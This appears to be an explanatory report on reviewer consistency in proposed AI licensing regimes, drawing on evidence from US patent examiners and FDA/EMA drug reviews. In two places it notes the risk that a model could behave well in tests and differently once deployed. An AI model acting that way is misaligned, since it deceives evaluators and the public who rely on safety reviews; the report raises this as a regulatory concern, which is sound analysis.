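# How consistent human reviewers would be in a pre-deployment AI licensing regime

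## What a license reviewer decides and how consistency is measured

A pre-deployment license is official permission that a developer needs before releasing a product. Governments already require one for vaccines, medicines and nuclear reactors. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and AI companies have proposed the same for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time. A company would apply, officials or appointed assessors would study its evidence, and the company could release the model only after they approved it.

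Suppose an agency gives the same file on an unreleased AI model to two equally competent reviewers who work separately, and one approves the model while the other refuses it. Its release would then depend on which reviewer was assigned the file. Applicants have a stake in how often competent reviewers disagree like this because they want the same treatment as their rivals, and the public has a stake because one of the two decisions must be a mistake. Few governments have reviewed AI models before release, so most of the evidence comes from older systems of review, such as patent offices and drug agencies.

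### Licensing proposals since 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed AI licensing to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes the proposals that followed. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that deploy sophisticated general-purpose models. A group that included OpenAI researchers suggested a license for wide deployment, which a developer would earn by showing that it met safety standards. The group thought development might also need a license, since thieves could steal a model before its release. *Certified Safe* (2024) called on governments to seriously consider approval regulation and listed groundwork they should lay first.

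Pre-deployment licensing returned to prominence in 2026. In May, Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said that models should reach the public once proven safe, "just like an FDA [US Food and Drug Administration] drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). An executive order in June disclaimed any mandatory license, but the Center for American Progress argues that the government's later actions amounted to one.

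*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills under discussion in Congress by December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, requiring approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also includes a power to block but sets no binding federal safety standards. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that another bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would require a permit even to work on advanced AI.

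A licensing law requires approval before a model is released, so a reviewer who is too unsure to decide holds up the release, whereas a power to block lets it go ahead unless someone uses that power. The reviewer may not be a government official, since MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent verification organizations, which the government would license under FRONTIER, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

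### What the reviewer reads, and against what standard

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework gives some idea of what a license application would contain. The applicant would supply information about the model and evidence of its own programs for risk management, data governance, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. The most important part of the application would be test results. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as how much it helps a novice who wants to make a pathogen. Safeguards tests measure how well the model's refusals, filters and monitoring withstand attempts to get around them. Much of this work is red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and look for flaws. The applicant might then tie the results together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

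The reviewer has to compare all this with a legal standard, and the drafts of 2026 leave much to judgment. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026), since revised, defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It also referred to "acceptable levels" of mitigation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft with nearly the same figures, but it would allow a block only where the threat is imminent, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

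Those numbers specify the size of the harm but not its probability. Two reviewers could accept every test result in the file, agree that the worst outcome would kill more than 50 people, and still reach different decisions because only one of them thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance is material. A legislature could narrow that gap by writing a probability into the law, but reviewers would then have to estimate the probability of harm, and their estimates would vary.

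### Why drug-style approval fits AI badly in places

Hassett's comparison with drugs is the common one, and *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines it most carefully. The paper defines approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on. This works in medicine because a molecule is an identifiable object, drug developers are well known and would struggle to run a clinical trial or market a new drug in secret, and, above all, the harms are mostly familiar. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, know how to measure it, and can use trials on large samples to estimate its probability.

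Frontier models lack several of these supports. The regulated product is hard to define, because a developer or customer can change a model's risk by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or embedding it in other software. The company that deploys a model may not have built it, and may know much less about it than the developer does. Dangerous models can also spread from countries with weaker rules.

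Carpenter and Ezell use the economist Frank Knight's strict definition of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. They suspect that AI poses a worse problem because it could cause harms that nobody has yet imagined. Red teams test only for problems that people think to look for. Carpenter and Ezell cite the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn that training might lead an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in use.

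Carpenter and Ezell rate enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the two greatest obstacles, but they do not call these permanent. American drug law began in 1906 without any veto over new drugs. It added review before marketing in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI testing could mature in the same way, although Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst risks may arise before it does.

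The missing indicators are probably the most serious of these problems for reviewer agreement. Two drug reviewers who disagree about a sign of liver damage can check the trial data and the record of comparable drugs. Reviewers of AI models have a much thinner record to consult, so they must fill the gap with personal judgment, which may differ from one reviewer to the next.

Guha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering whether licensing is feasible. Their first doubt is about the standard itself. Crash tests work because engineers know how people use cars and can imitate real collisions, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate. Developers also revise their systems often, and a revision can change behavior, so a regulator must say when a change is large enough to need a new license. The FDA has approved some medical devices that contain AI along with a plan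 for limited future changes, but each of those devices does one narrow job, and Guha and colleagues are not confident that the method would work for general-purpose models.

They also doubt the agency itself, which would need technical staff whom governments find hard to hire and keep. It might receive far more applications than its designers expected as cheaper methods let more developers build strong models, and some developers would evade it from abroad. Its workload would depend on which models the law covers. The Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026 would cover only models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them, as Stan noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

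Press reports in 2023 described a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave students pointers on pandemic pathogens. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia and concluded that the added risk from the models was unclear. Their finding is weak evidence about current models, but reviewers may still reach opposite decisions on the same capability test result if one asks what the model can do and another asks what it adds to a library and a search engine.

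### Noise, bias and leniency

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, devoted the book *Noise* to disagreements of this kind. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. The word "unwanted" matters: as Kahneman explains in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, nobody needs film critics to agree, but an organization that issues decisions usually means to speak with one voice. Bias is the average error, the amount by which judgments miss in the same direction. The two combine in a simple equation:

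mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the correct risk score for a model is 10, and four reviewers give it 10, 14, 16 and 20. Their average is 15, so the bias is 5 and the bias term is its square, 25. The scores lie 5, 1, 1 and 5 points from their own average, and the mean of the squares of those distances, 13, is the noise term. The total error is the sum of the two terms, 38, which is also the mean of the squares of the reviewers' distances from the correct score (0, 4, 6 and 10). Cutting the noise term from 13 to 3 would lower the total error as much as cutting the bias term from 25 to 15, and an agency could cut the noise without knowing that the correct score was 10.

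Noise comes in three kinds, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates from other professions:

- Level noise is variation between people's general levels. Some judges sentence bank robbers more severely than other judges do, across the board. In licensing this is a difference in leniency, a reviewer's tendency to approve more often than colleagues who judge comparable cases.
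- Pattern noise is variation in how people react to particular cases. Insurance underwriters price a specific policy differently. One license reviewer might worry about cyberattacks and rest easy about biology while a colleague does the reverse, and the two could still approve equally many models.
- Occasion noise is variation within one person from day to day, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on two dates.

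The amount of noise can be large. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating relates to actual performance, and that noise accounts for the rest. People inside an organization tend not to notice. Executives at one insurance company expected underwriters' figures for the same case to vary by about 10 percent, but the actual variation was around 55 percent. Kahneman's explanation is that noise, unlike bias, can't be seen in a single decision and only appears when someone compares many. An applicant who is refused a license sees only their own decision, so they couldn't detect noise this way.

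Reviewers can be consistent and still make bad decisions. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates this with a team at a shooting arcade whose shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye. License reviewers would agree perfectly if they approved every application. More realistically, if a model behaved well only because it was being tested, every reviewer who relied on that test would wrongly approve it, and an audit of their consistency would not detect the error. Clear rules can also produce consistent errors. Guha and colleagues point out that a license requirement based on computing power may miss small models that perform as well as large ones, and it would miss them no matter who applied it.

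### Two ways to measure consistency

The direct way to measure consistency is double review, in which two or more reviewers judge the same file separately and an auditor compares their decisions. Kahneman calls the organized version a noise audit. The reviewers get a realistic case and a precise question, and the auditor measures only the spread of their answers, without needing to know which answer is right. This is a great advantage when the truth about a catastrophic risk may never be known. Double review also detects every kind of noise. To isolate occasion noise, the auditor can give a reviewer the same file again, unannounced, some months later. The drawbacks are that each file takes the time of several experts, and that people may read more or less carefully when they know their decision will have no effect.

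The other method needs no repeat reviews. If an office assigns cases to reviewers at random, then over many cases each reviewer receives a similar mix of strong and weak applications, so a lasting difference in approval rates must come from the reviewers. Researchers can do this with ordinary records of real decisions, and they can track what happened to products that a lenient reviewer approved and a strict one would have refused.

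Random assignment reveals how lenient each reviewer is but very little about pattern noise. The gap between two reviewers' approval rates gives only the minimum rate at which they would disagree, which is often well below the actual rate. If one reviewer approves 70% of files and another 40%, they would disagree on at least 30% of them. They could disagree on as many as 90%, because the files the strict reviewer approves could include all those the lenient one refuses. Two reviewers who each approve half the files could disagree on every one.

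Comparing reviewers' approval rates also takes many cases. If reviewers approve about half of their files and each handles 100, luck alone typically produces a gap of about 7 percentage points between two equally lenient reviewers. With ten files each, the typical gap is about 22 points, enough to hide all but very large differences in leniency. A licensing office that dealt with a handful of companies might need years to collect enough cases to compare its reviewers reliably, so it would have to use double review.

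### How often two reviewers would disagree

Double review yields two numbers that people easily confuse, the correlation between reviewers' scores and the share of files on which their decisions differ. A simple model connects them. Each reviewer forms an overall score for a file and approves it if the score is above a cutoff. Across files the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the two reviewers' scores have correlation r, and half of all files pass. Then the reviewers disagree on a share of files equal to

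arccos(r) / π

We can see why geometrically by measuring both scores from the cutoff in standard units. If X is the first reviewer's score, the second's is rX + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is the part of the second reviewer's reaction that is unrelated to the first's. On a plot of X against Z, the files scatter evenly in all directions around the center. Each reviewer approves everything on one side of a straight line through the center, and the two lines are tilted from each other by an angle of arccos(r). The reviewers disagree about the files in two opposite wedges between the lines. Each wedge spans arccos(r) out of a full circle of 2π, so they disagree about arccos(r)/π of the files.

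At r = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees out of 180, so the reviewers disagree on one third of files. At r = 0.9, which would be high for most fields of expert judgment, they disagree on about 14%. If Sibony's figure for performance ratings describes shares of variance, two raters would correlate at about 0.25 and disagree on 42% of pass-or-fail decisions.

The rate at which two reviewers disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate. When one approves a file and the other refuses it, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on a third of files, their error rates must average at least one sixth. Agreement does not set a maximum error rate, because r rises with shared mistakes as well as shared insights.

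The assumption that half of files pass is the harshest one for the reviewers. Companies would hardly submit models that they expected to fail, so a real office might approve nine in ten. Under the same model, the figures then look like this:

| Correlation between reviewers | Files in dispute, half pass | Files in dispute, nine in ten pass | Refusals that the other reviewer would have approved, nine in ten pass |
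|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no relation) | 50% | 18% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 14% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 6% | 31% |

With a correlation of 0.5 and a high approval rate, the office could truthfully report that its reviewers agree on 86% of files. Yet the other reviewer would have approved about two thirds of the models that one reviewer refused. A refused applicant therefore has a strong reason to seek a different reviewer.

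## Patent examiners in the United States

Patent offices keep some of the best records of how reviewers decide. A US patent lets its owner exclude others from using an invention for up to 20 years. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) grants one only after a trained examiner has checked a technical application against a legal standard, much as a license reviewer would. GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), an audit for the US Congress, reports that the office had 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024. That year the office received about 527,000 new applications and granted about 365,000 patents. The USPTO's public database names the examiner responsible for each application, so researchers can compare thousands of people who do the same job.

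### From filing to decision

A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, which define what the applicant wants to own. The patent office sends it to an art unit, a team of roughly eight to twenty examiners who cover one technical field, and the unit's supervisor assigns it to one of them. That examiner searches for prior art, meaning relevant earlier patents and publications, and checks whether the claims meet the legal requirements. The invention must be of a kind that the law allows people to patent, and it must be useful, new, clearly disclosed and not obvious to a skilled person in the field.

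Obviousness takes the most work to assess. An examiner can show that an invention is not new by finding a single earlier document that covers it, but showing that it is obvious usually means combining several documents and explaining why a skilled person would have done the same.

The examiner writes a first letter that accepts or rejects the claims, the applicant amends them or argues back, and the examiner then allows the patent or issues a "final" rejection. Two rules favor the applicant. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't set out a reason for rejection must grant the patent. The applicant can also appeal a final rejection or start the process again. Examiners spend only about 19 hours on the average application, even though the case may take years.

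### How far examiners differ

Iain Cockburn, Samuel Kortum and Scott Stern did much of the early work on differences between examiners. They found that patents granted by some examiners survived court challenges more often than those granted by others, and concluded that "there may be as many patent offices as patent examiners". Because they studied only issued patents, they could not compare how often examiners approved applications.

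Lemley and Sampat (2009), in *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate*, followed nearly 10,000 applications filed in January 2001. By June 2008, 70.5% of them had become patents. After adjusting for art unit, the most experienced examiners had a grant rate 11.3 percentage points higher than the newest ones. Examiners who searched more thoroughly granted fewer applications. Those who found most of the earlier patents themselves (the 95th percentile) had a grant rate about 8 points lower than those who rarely did (the 5th).

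*Patent Trial and Appeal Board's Consistency-Enhancing Function* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) gives the fullest measure of how much grant rates vary between examiners, covering more than 15,000 examiners and nearly four million applications. The average examiner granted about 67% of applications, with a standard deviation across examiners of about 20 percentage points. If grant rates are roughly normally distributed, two examiners picked at random would differ by about 23 points on average. Chance explains little of this variation, since it would produce a standard deviation of only about 3 points if each examiner decided about 260 applications, the average in the data.

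Two examiners that far apart would disagree on at least 23% of files. That figure is too high for colleagues in the same unit, because part of the gap comes from differences between technical fields. When Frakes and Wasserman adjusted for field, year, applicant size, and the examiner's grade and experience, the spread narrowed somewhat but stayed far wider than chance would produce.

Lemley and Sampat also have evidence on which applications examiners disagree about. They traced 2,761 of their applications to the European Patent Office (EPO), which had judged the same inventions separately. When the EPO had granted a patent, the US examiner's experience made no detectable difference to the US result. When the EPO had rejected the application, experienced US examiners were more likely than new ones to grant it. Lemley and Sampat don't treat European decisions as a definitive measure of merit,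 but if those decisions are even a rough guide, leniency matters mainly for weak applications. If AI licensing followed the same pattern, a developer's chance of approval would depend on the reviewer's leniency mainly when its application was weak.

### Whether assignment is random

These comparisons assume that supervisors assign applications roughly at random. Some do, giving the oldest waiting application to whichever examiner finishes first. Lemley and Sampat's interviews suggested that examiners' familiarity with a technology also affects who gets an application, but that supervisors do not judge an application's merits before assigning it.

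Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, used data on 2.7 million applications and 12,338 examiners to test the assumption that applications are randomly assigned within a unit. Under random assignment, an examiner who handles a tenth of a unit's applications should receive about a tenth of those in each narrow technology class. They found that examiners' work was much more concentrated in particular classes than that. Even within a class, applications with similar wording were more likely to go to the same examiner. Specialization was strongest in biotechnology, chemistry, mechanical engineering and semiconductors, and weaker in computing.

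Specialization would distort the comparisons little if it were unrelated to the strength of the applications. An earlier version of the study, Righi and Simcoe (2017), found no sign that particular examiners received more important or broader applications. In the 2018 revision, Righi and Simcoe found that importance and breadth were unevenly distributed across examiners. They measured importance by the number of countries where the applicant had filed and breadth by the length of the first claim. Specialization by technology accounts for most of the unevenness, and they still found no evidence that supervisors steer the most important or broadest applications to particular examiners.

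Specialist examiners also grant fewer patents and narrow the claims more, perhaps because they know where to find prior art. A low grant rate may therefore reflect an examiner's subject or expertise as well as strictness, and the raw spread in grant rates overstates differences in leniency by an unknown amount.

USPTO later planned to move further away from assigning applications by chance. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that from October 2020 it intended to match each application automatically to the examiner best suited to it. An AI licensing office would have good reason to do the same, since a specialist in biological weapons may know little about cyberattacks. But without chance assignment, it would lose the easiest way to measure its reviewers' leniency, and applicants might learn to predict who would review their application.

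### Less time, more grants

Following the same examiner over time avoids most of this difficulty. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) uses data on 1.4 million applications to track about 9,000 examiners through promotions. A later version appeared in a journal in 2017.

Examiners climb the federal pay scale from grades such as GS-7 to GS-14, and the office expects them to work faster at each step. A GS-14 examiner gets about half as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner. The table shows the hours allowed in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and compound tools, one of the simplest. The last two columns show how far the same examiners' grant rates rose above their GS-7 level, across all fields. The first of these columns uses the simplest model, and the second uses a model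 that estimates the effect of years of experience separately.

| Pay grade | Hours, AI | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate (points), simplest model | Rise in grant rate (points), experience separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
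| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | 10.2 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

In all of Frakes and Wasserman's models, the grant rate rises by 9 to 19 percentage points from GS-7 to GS-14. They estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7, the office's overall grant rate of 68% would fall by about 14 points, which would mean 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

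Much of the gap in grant rates that Lemley and Sampat found between new and experienced examiners may come from the tighter time limits that accompany promotion, although promotion changes other things too. Experience itself seems to lower grant rates after the first few years. Grant rates jumped when examiners were promoted, but examiners who stayed at one grade eventually granted less, and by their ninth year at GS-14 their grant rate was about 7 points lower than when they arrived.

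Weaker supervision is harder to rule out as a cause of the higher grant rates. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign decisions without a senior colleague, which could encourage carelessness. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions that didn't let them do this, although supervisors may informally relax their checks as examiners advance. Other evidence favors the time explanation. Obviousness rejections, which take the most work, fell more consistently than other kinds, and examiners contributed a smaller share of the prior art cited in the patents they granted.

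The mix of applications could also have changed as examiners were promoted. Frakes and Wasserman checked this using the share of applications from large organizations, which an examiner cannot influence. That share rose by about 4.5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-12, then stayed flat, so the later promotions provide better evidence. From GS-12 to GS-14, an examiner's allotted hours fall by about a quarter, and the grant rate rises by an estimated 7.6 percentage points in one of the table's models and 8.8 in the other.

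The quality of the extra patents is less certain. Owners must pay to keep patents in force, so they tend to abandon those of little value. Patents granted by examiners at GS-14 were 21 percentage points less likely to be renewed after four years than those granted at GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight. Frakes and Wasserman infer that the extra patents were weaker than average. But the extra patents can't explain the whole drop. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that they make up only about a quarter of the patents GS-14 examiners issue, so even if owners had abandoned them all, the eight-year renewal rate would have fallen by only about 23 points. Promotion may also have weakened patents that the examiner would have granted anyway, or something unrelated to examination time may have lowered renewals. Citations from later patents, another sign of value, fell by only about 6% between GS-11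 and GS-14.

The direct evidence is much stronger for the rise in grants than for the harm it did, since nobody re-examined the patents to see whether they were valid. In AI licensing, the direction of the effect would depend on whether the reviewer or the developer has the burden of proof. Time pressure leads to more approvals when the reviewer has to find a reason to refuse, as in patent law or a system where developers can release a model unless the regulator blocks it. If developers had to prove that their models were safe, hurried reviewers might refuse more applications, unless a deadline forced them to approve.

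### Hiring year, colleagues and deadlines

Examiners also keep habits from their first years on the job. Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Patent Office Cohorts*, compared examiners by the year they were hired, adjusting for their experience and the year of each decision. Those hired in 1993 had grant rates about 11 percentage points higher than those hired in the late 2000s. A campaign for higher patent quality that began in 2003 and 2004 may partly explain the gap. Grant rates fell among all examiners around then, but examiners hired after the campaign began started with lower rates and stayed lower.

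New examiners also pick up habits from the people around them. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Learning in the Workplace*, Frakes and Wasserman measured how examiners' grant rates changed when the membership of their art unit changed. When the typical grant rate of an examiner's colleagues rose by one standard deviation, the grant rate of an examiner in the first two years of the job rose by about 7.6 percentage points. Changes in colleagues after those two years had less influence. Colleagues had considerably more influence than supervisors, and colleagues who worked from home at least four days a week had less influence than other colleagues.

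If an agency trained all its first AI reviewers together, they would probably agree more often, but they would also share any mistakes in their training. The patent evidence suggests that later instructions would not fully correct those mistakes. Separate teams for biology and cybersecurity might each develop their own standard for acceptable risk.

Production deadlines are another possible source of noise. The patent office measures examiners' output every two weeks and every quarter, and Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Procrastination at the Patent Office?*, confirm that examiners finish a substantial share of reviews at the end of these periods. If haste affects judgment, an application's outcome could depend on the week in which the examiner reached it, but this pattern does not prove that examiners procrastinate or that their late decisions are wrong.

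### How applicants game examination

The simplest way to game the patent system is to keep applying after a rejection. After a final rejection, an applicant can request continued examination or file a new application based on the old one, known as a continuation. Lemley and Sampat point out that the office has no real way to reject an application for good. Continuations tend to return to the same examiner, who must keep justifying the rejection while other applications wait. The applicant is therefore usually putting pressure on one examiner rather than shopping for another.

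Frakes and Wasserman have argued that the office's finances add to the pressure, because it collects a fee when it issues a patent. In a proposal for the Hamilton Project, they recommended limiting repeat applications, raising examination fees, abolishing the issuance fee and giving examiners more time, particularly senior ones. An AI developer could likewise make a small change to a refused model and apply again. A licensing office would need a rule about how much a model must change before its case is reopened, and the office's income should not depend on approvals.

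Applicants may also be able to influence who reads their file. The management scholars Benjamin Barber and Luis Diestre argue that companies avoid strict examiners by choosing when to cite relevant earlier patents. This tactic is plausible because, when an office assigns files to reviewers by subject, applicants can affect the assignment through what they include in the initial filing.

A third route is the examiner's career. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners grant more patents to the firms that later hire them, and are also lenient toward other potential employers. This can happen without a bribe, because examiners can see where their next job may come from. The risk would be greater in AI licensing if only a few companies applied and those companies also employed most of the people qualified to review them. Requiring reviewers to wait before joining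 an applicant would reduce the temptation, but might make the agency's jobs harder to fill.

### Appeals and second reviews

Applicants can appeal an examiner's rejection to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, where at least three administrative judges hear each case. Since late 2012, outsiders have also had a practical way to challenge granted patents there. Frakes and Wasserman (2019) asked whether the board makes examiners more consistent with one another.

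The board tends to correct the examiners who need correcting. Examiners in the strictest quarter were 29 percentage points more likely than those in the most lenient quarter to have a rejection reversed at some point. Part of the difference arises because strict examiners issue more rejections, but the board also reversed a larger share of their final rejections. Outsiders were more likely to challenge the work of lenient examiners.

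Examiners then changed their behavior slightly. After a first reversal, an examiner's grant rate rose by nearly 2 percentage points. The rise began before the decision, which casts some doubt on whether the reversal caused it. But when Frakes and Wasserman counted from the day the applicant gave notice of appeal, the rise began then, as expected if examiners respond to the appeal itself. After a first challenge to a patent they had granted, examiners' grant rates fell by only about half a point in two years, too little to distinguish from no change. The fall reached about 1.5 points after a little more than three years.

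Frakes and Wasserman suggest several reasons for the difference. When an applicant appeals a rejection, the examiner discusses it with senior colleagues, writes a defense and, if the appeal succeeds, gets the application back with an instruction to grant it. When someone challenges a granted patent, the examiner takes no part, and the board does not send the examiner its decision. Such challenges are also rarer and far more expensive. In fiscal year 2017 the board decided about 1,500 of them, compared with over 14,000 appeals against rejections. A typical appeal against a rejection cost less than $10,000, while each side in a challenge could expect to pay $350,000 if the case went through a further appeal.

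The comparison between the two responses is imperfect, because the data show when an outsider filed a challenge but not whether it succeeded. A change of 2 points is also small compared with a standard deviation of 20, and Frakes and Wasserman did not directly measure whether the overall spread narrowed. Still, the board does better than most of the few appeal bodies that researchers have studied, including the one for US immigration cases.

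The imbalance would matter more for AI because a developer that is refused a license has the money and motive to appeal, while the people whom a dangerous model might harm may not know that an agency approved it. If only refusals were appealed, reviewers would mostly learn to approve more. For patents, Frakes and Wasserman propose that the office check more of the work of its most lenient examiners and send examiners the results of challenges to patents they approved. A licensing agency could do both without waiting for a complaint.

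In 2000, after criticism of patents on methods of doing business, the patent office introduced a "second pair of eyes" review, in which another examiner looked at business-method applications that the first was ready to allow. The share that the office allowed fell sharply. Any requirement for two approvals lowers the approval rate, so the drop does not by itself show that the second examiner caught bad patents. For example, if two reviewers each pass half of all files and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, then under the model in the previous section both would approve only a third of the files. A second check reduces false approvals but increases false refusals, which may be a sensible trade when a false approval could be catastrophic.

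### Two offices, one invention

At the EPO, three technically qualified examiners routinely decide together whether to grant or refuse a patent, and they can add a legally qualified member. One of the three normally conducts the examination up to the decision, so the application does not get three separate reviews. The other two may correct that examiner's mistakes, but they start from that examiner's account of the file.

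Among the applications Lemley and Sampat studied, 2,761 inventions went to both the US patent office and the European Patent Office (EPO). By June 2008 the EPO had granted patents on 46% of them. It had granted about 52% of those that the US office approved, while the US office had granted 88% of those that the EPO approved. These figures imply that the US office granted about 78%, and that the two offices reached different results on about 43%. If both had decided at random with the same grant rates, they would have differed on about 52%, not much more often than they did.

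Most of the disagreement reflects the difference in leniency, since the gap between 78% and 46% accounts for 32 points of it. The true rate of disagreement was probably below 43%, because some European applications were still pending and applicants had withdrawn others, sometimes perhaps for commercial reasons. The two offices also apply different laws. For these reasons, the comparison cannot show whether three examiners are more consistent than one. It does suggest that an AI developer approved in one country could not count on approval in another, even if both agencies reviewed the same evidence.

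### New targets since 2025

The USPTO has raised its demands on examiners since the studies of time pressure appeared. Under the rules in its *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), for the fiscal year that began in October 2025, examiners must meet 100% of their production target for a satisfactory rating, up from 95%. The standard time allowance still ranges from about 19 to 35 hours depending on the technology, and GS-14 examiners still get about half as long as those at GS-7. Most GS-15 examiners must produce about 7% more than before. Examiners also no longer automatically get the extra hour for second and later interviews with an applicant, though a supervisor can restore it.

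The same rules add checks on quality. Supervisors must review at least four pieces of each examiner's work in depth every quarter, twice as many as before. They must also review, more briefly, every first decision by senior examiners before the office sends it out. Senior examiners have the least time per application, so Frakes and Wasserman's results suggest that this check is most useful for them. Quality and output now each count for 40% of an examiner's rating, up from 30%.

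Whether more supervision will help depends on how well supervisors review examiners' work. GAO found that supervisors did not have to choose work at random for review, could leave some errors out of an examiner's rating, and could pass an examiner even if every piece of work reviewed contained an error. By the office's own figures for 2023, between 92% and 98% of patents met each of the four main legal requirements, but only 84% met all four, so about one in six was a false approval. The nearly 50 examiners in GAO's discussion groups said that they put output before quality.

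Robertson (2025) reported in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* that some examiners expected the new targets to make this worse. No study has yet measured the effect on grant rates or on the differences between examiners. The office is also recruiting, and its budget provides for 1,500 more examiners, according to Datta and Shinbashi (2026) of the law firm Buchalter. If earlier hiring patterns hold, these recruits may keep the habits they learn in a high-output period throughout their careers.

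The faster pace has begun to reduce the queue. USPTO (2026) announced in April that examiners had issued more first decisions so far that fiscal year than the office had received new applications, for the first time in nearly a decade. Its director, John Squires, said the office was steadily releasing AI tools to assist examiners. Examiners who search less tend to grant more patents, so search tools could make decisions more consistent. But examiners who all relied on the same tool would miss the same documents.

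## Drug reviewers in the United States and Europe

A patent examiner mostly works alone, while drug agencies assign a team of specialists to each application. The FDA, which Hassett offered as the model for AI, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) separately review many of the same drugs. This is close to a large-scale double review, and staff of the two agencies have compared their decisions.

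### How a team judges a drug

The FDA gets involved long before a company applies for approval, because the company must send it the plans for any test of a new drug on people. FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* lists who reads these plans. Medical officers advise on the protocol (the written plan of a trial) and on its endpoints, the outcomes the trial will measure, such as survival or blood pressure. Statisticians study the planned analysis and later check whether the company followed it. Other specialists examine the animal studies, how the body absorbs the drug, and the manufacturing.

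The application includes raw trial data, such as individual patients' laboratory results. The FDA differs from other regulators in requiring this data, according to RAPS (2022), a society for people who work in drug regulation. FDA reviewers can therefore redo the company's analysis. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable*, from an archived FDA handbook, describes a reviewer who disputes which patients the company counted and reanalyzes the drug's effectiveness using a different group.

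Each specialist then writes a separate evaluation with a recommendation, and a division or office director decides. In the center that handles vaccines and gene therapies, the FDA's *SOPP 8401* (2026) requires the division director and any supervisors in between to review each specialist's memo. A final summary must record any disagreements within the team and how it resolved them. If the FDA does not approve the drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the remaining problems and what the company could do about them. The FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside scientists and public representatives on difficult questions, but it is free to reject their advice.

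This review is more thorough than the 19-hour review a patent gets, but it is still not a double review, because the toxicologist and the statistician answer different questions. Neither can correct the other's judgment on the main question, whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The team advises on that question, and one official signs the decision.

Europe spreads the final judgment among more people than the United States does. Two members of EMA's scientific committee lead the evaluation, the committee adopts an opinion, and the European Commission makes the legal decision. European reviewers usually have less usable data than American reviewers, because applicants send them summaries or PDF listings of patient data, which are hard to reanalyze. EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* describes a pilot, begun in 2022, that uses data in electronic form instead.

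### How often the two agencies agree

Mwango Kashoki and colleagues at the FDA and EMA compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new drugs between 2014 and 2016. According to Paquet's summary of the study, the agencies' first decisions matched on 91% of applications, and agreement rose to 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports that the FDA at first declined eight drugs that EMA approved, while EMA at first declined only one that the FDA approved. The agencies still disagreed on two drugs at the end, both approved only in Europe.

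The agencies most often split because they drew different conclusions about whether a drug worked, and next most often because they had seen different evidence. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so by the time EMA received an application there might be another trial, or longer follow-up of the same patients. Most of the drugs that the FDA approved on a second attempt were approved after the company sent the FDA data that EMA had already received in its first review. Some of the 9% disagreement therefore came from the order in which companies applied.

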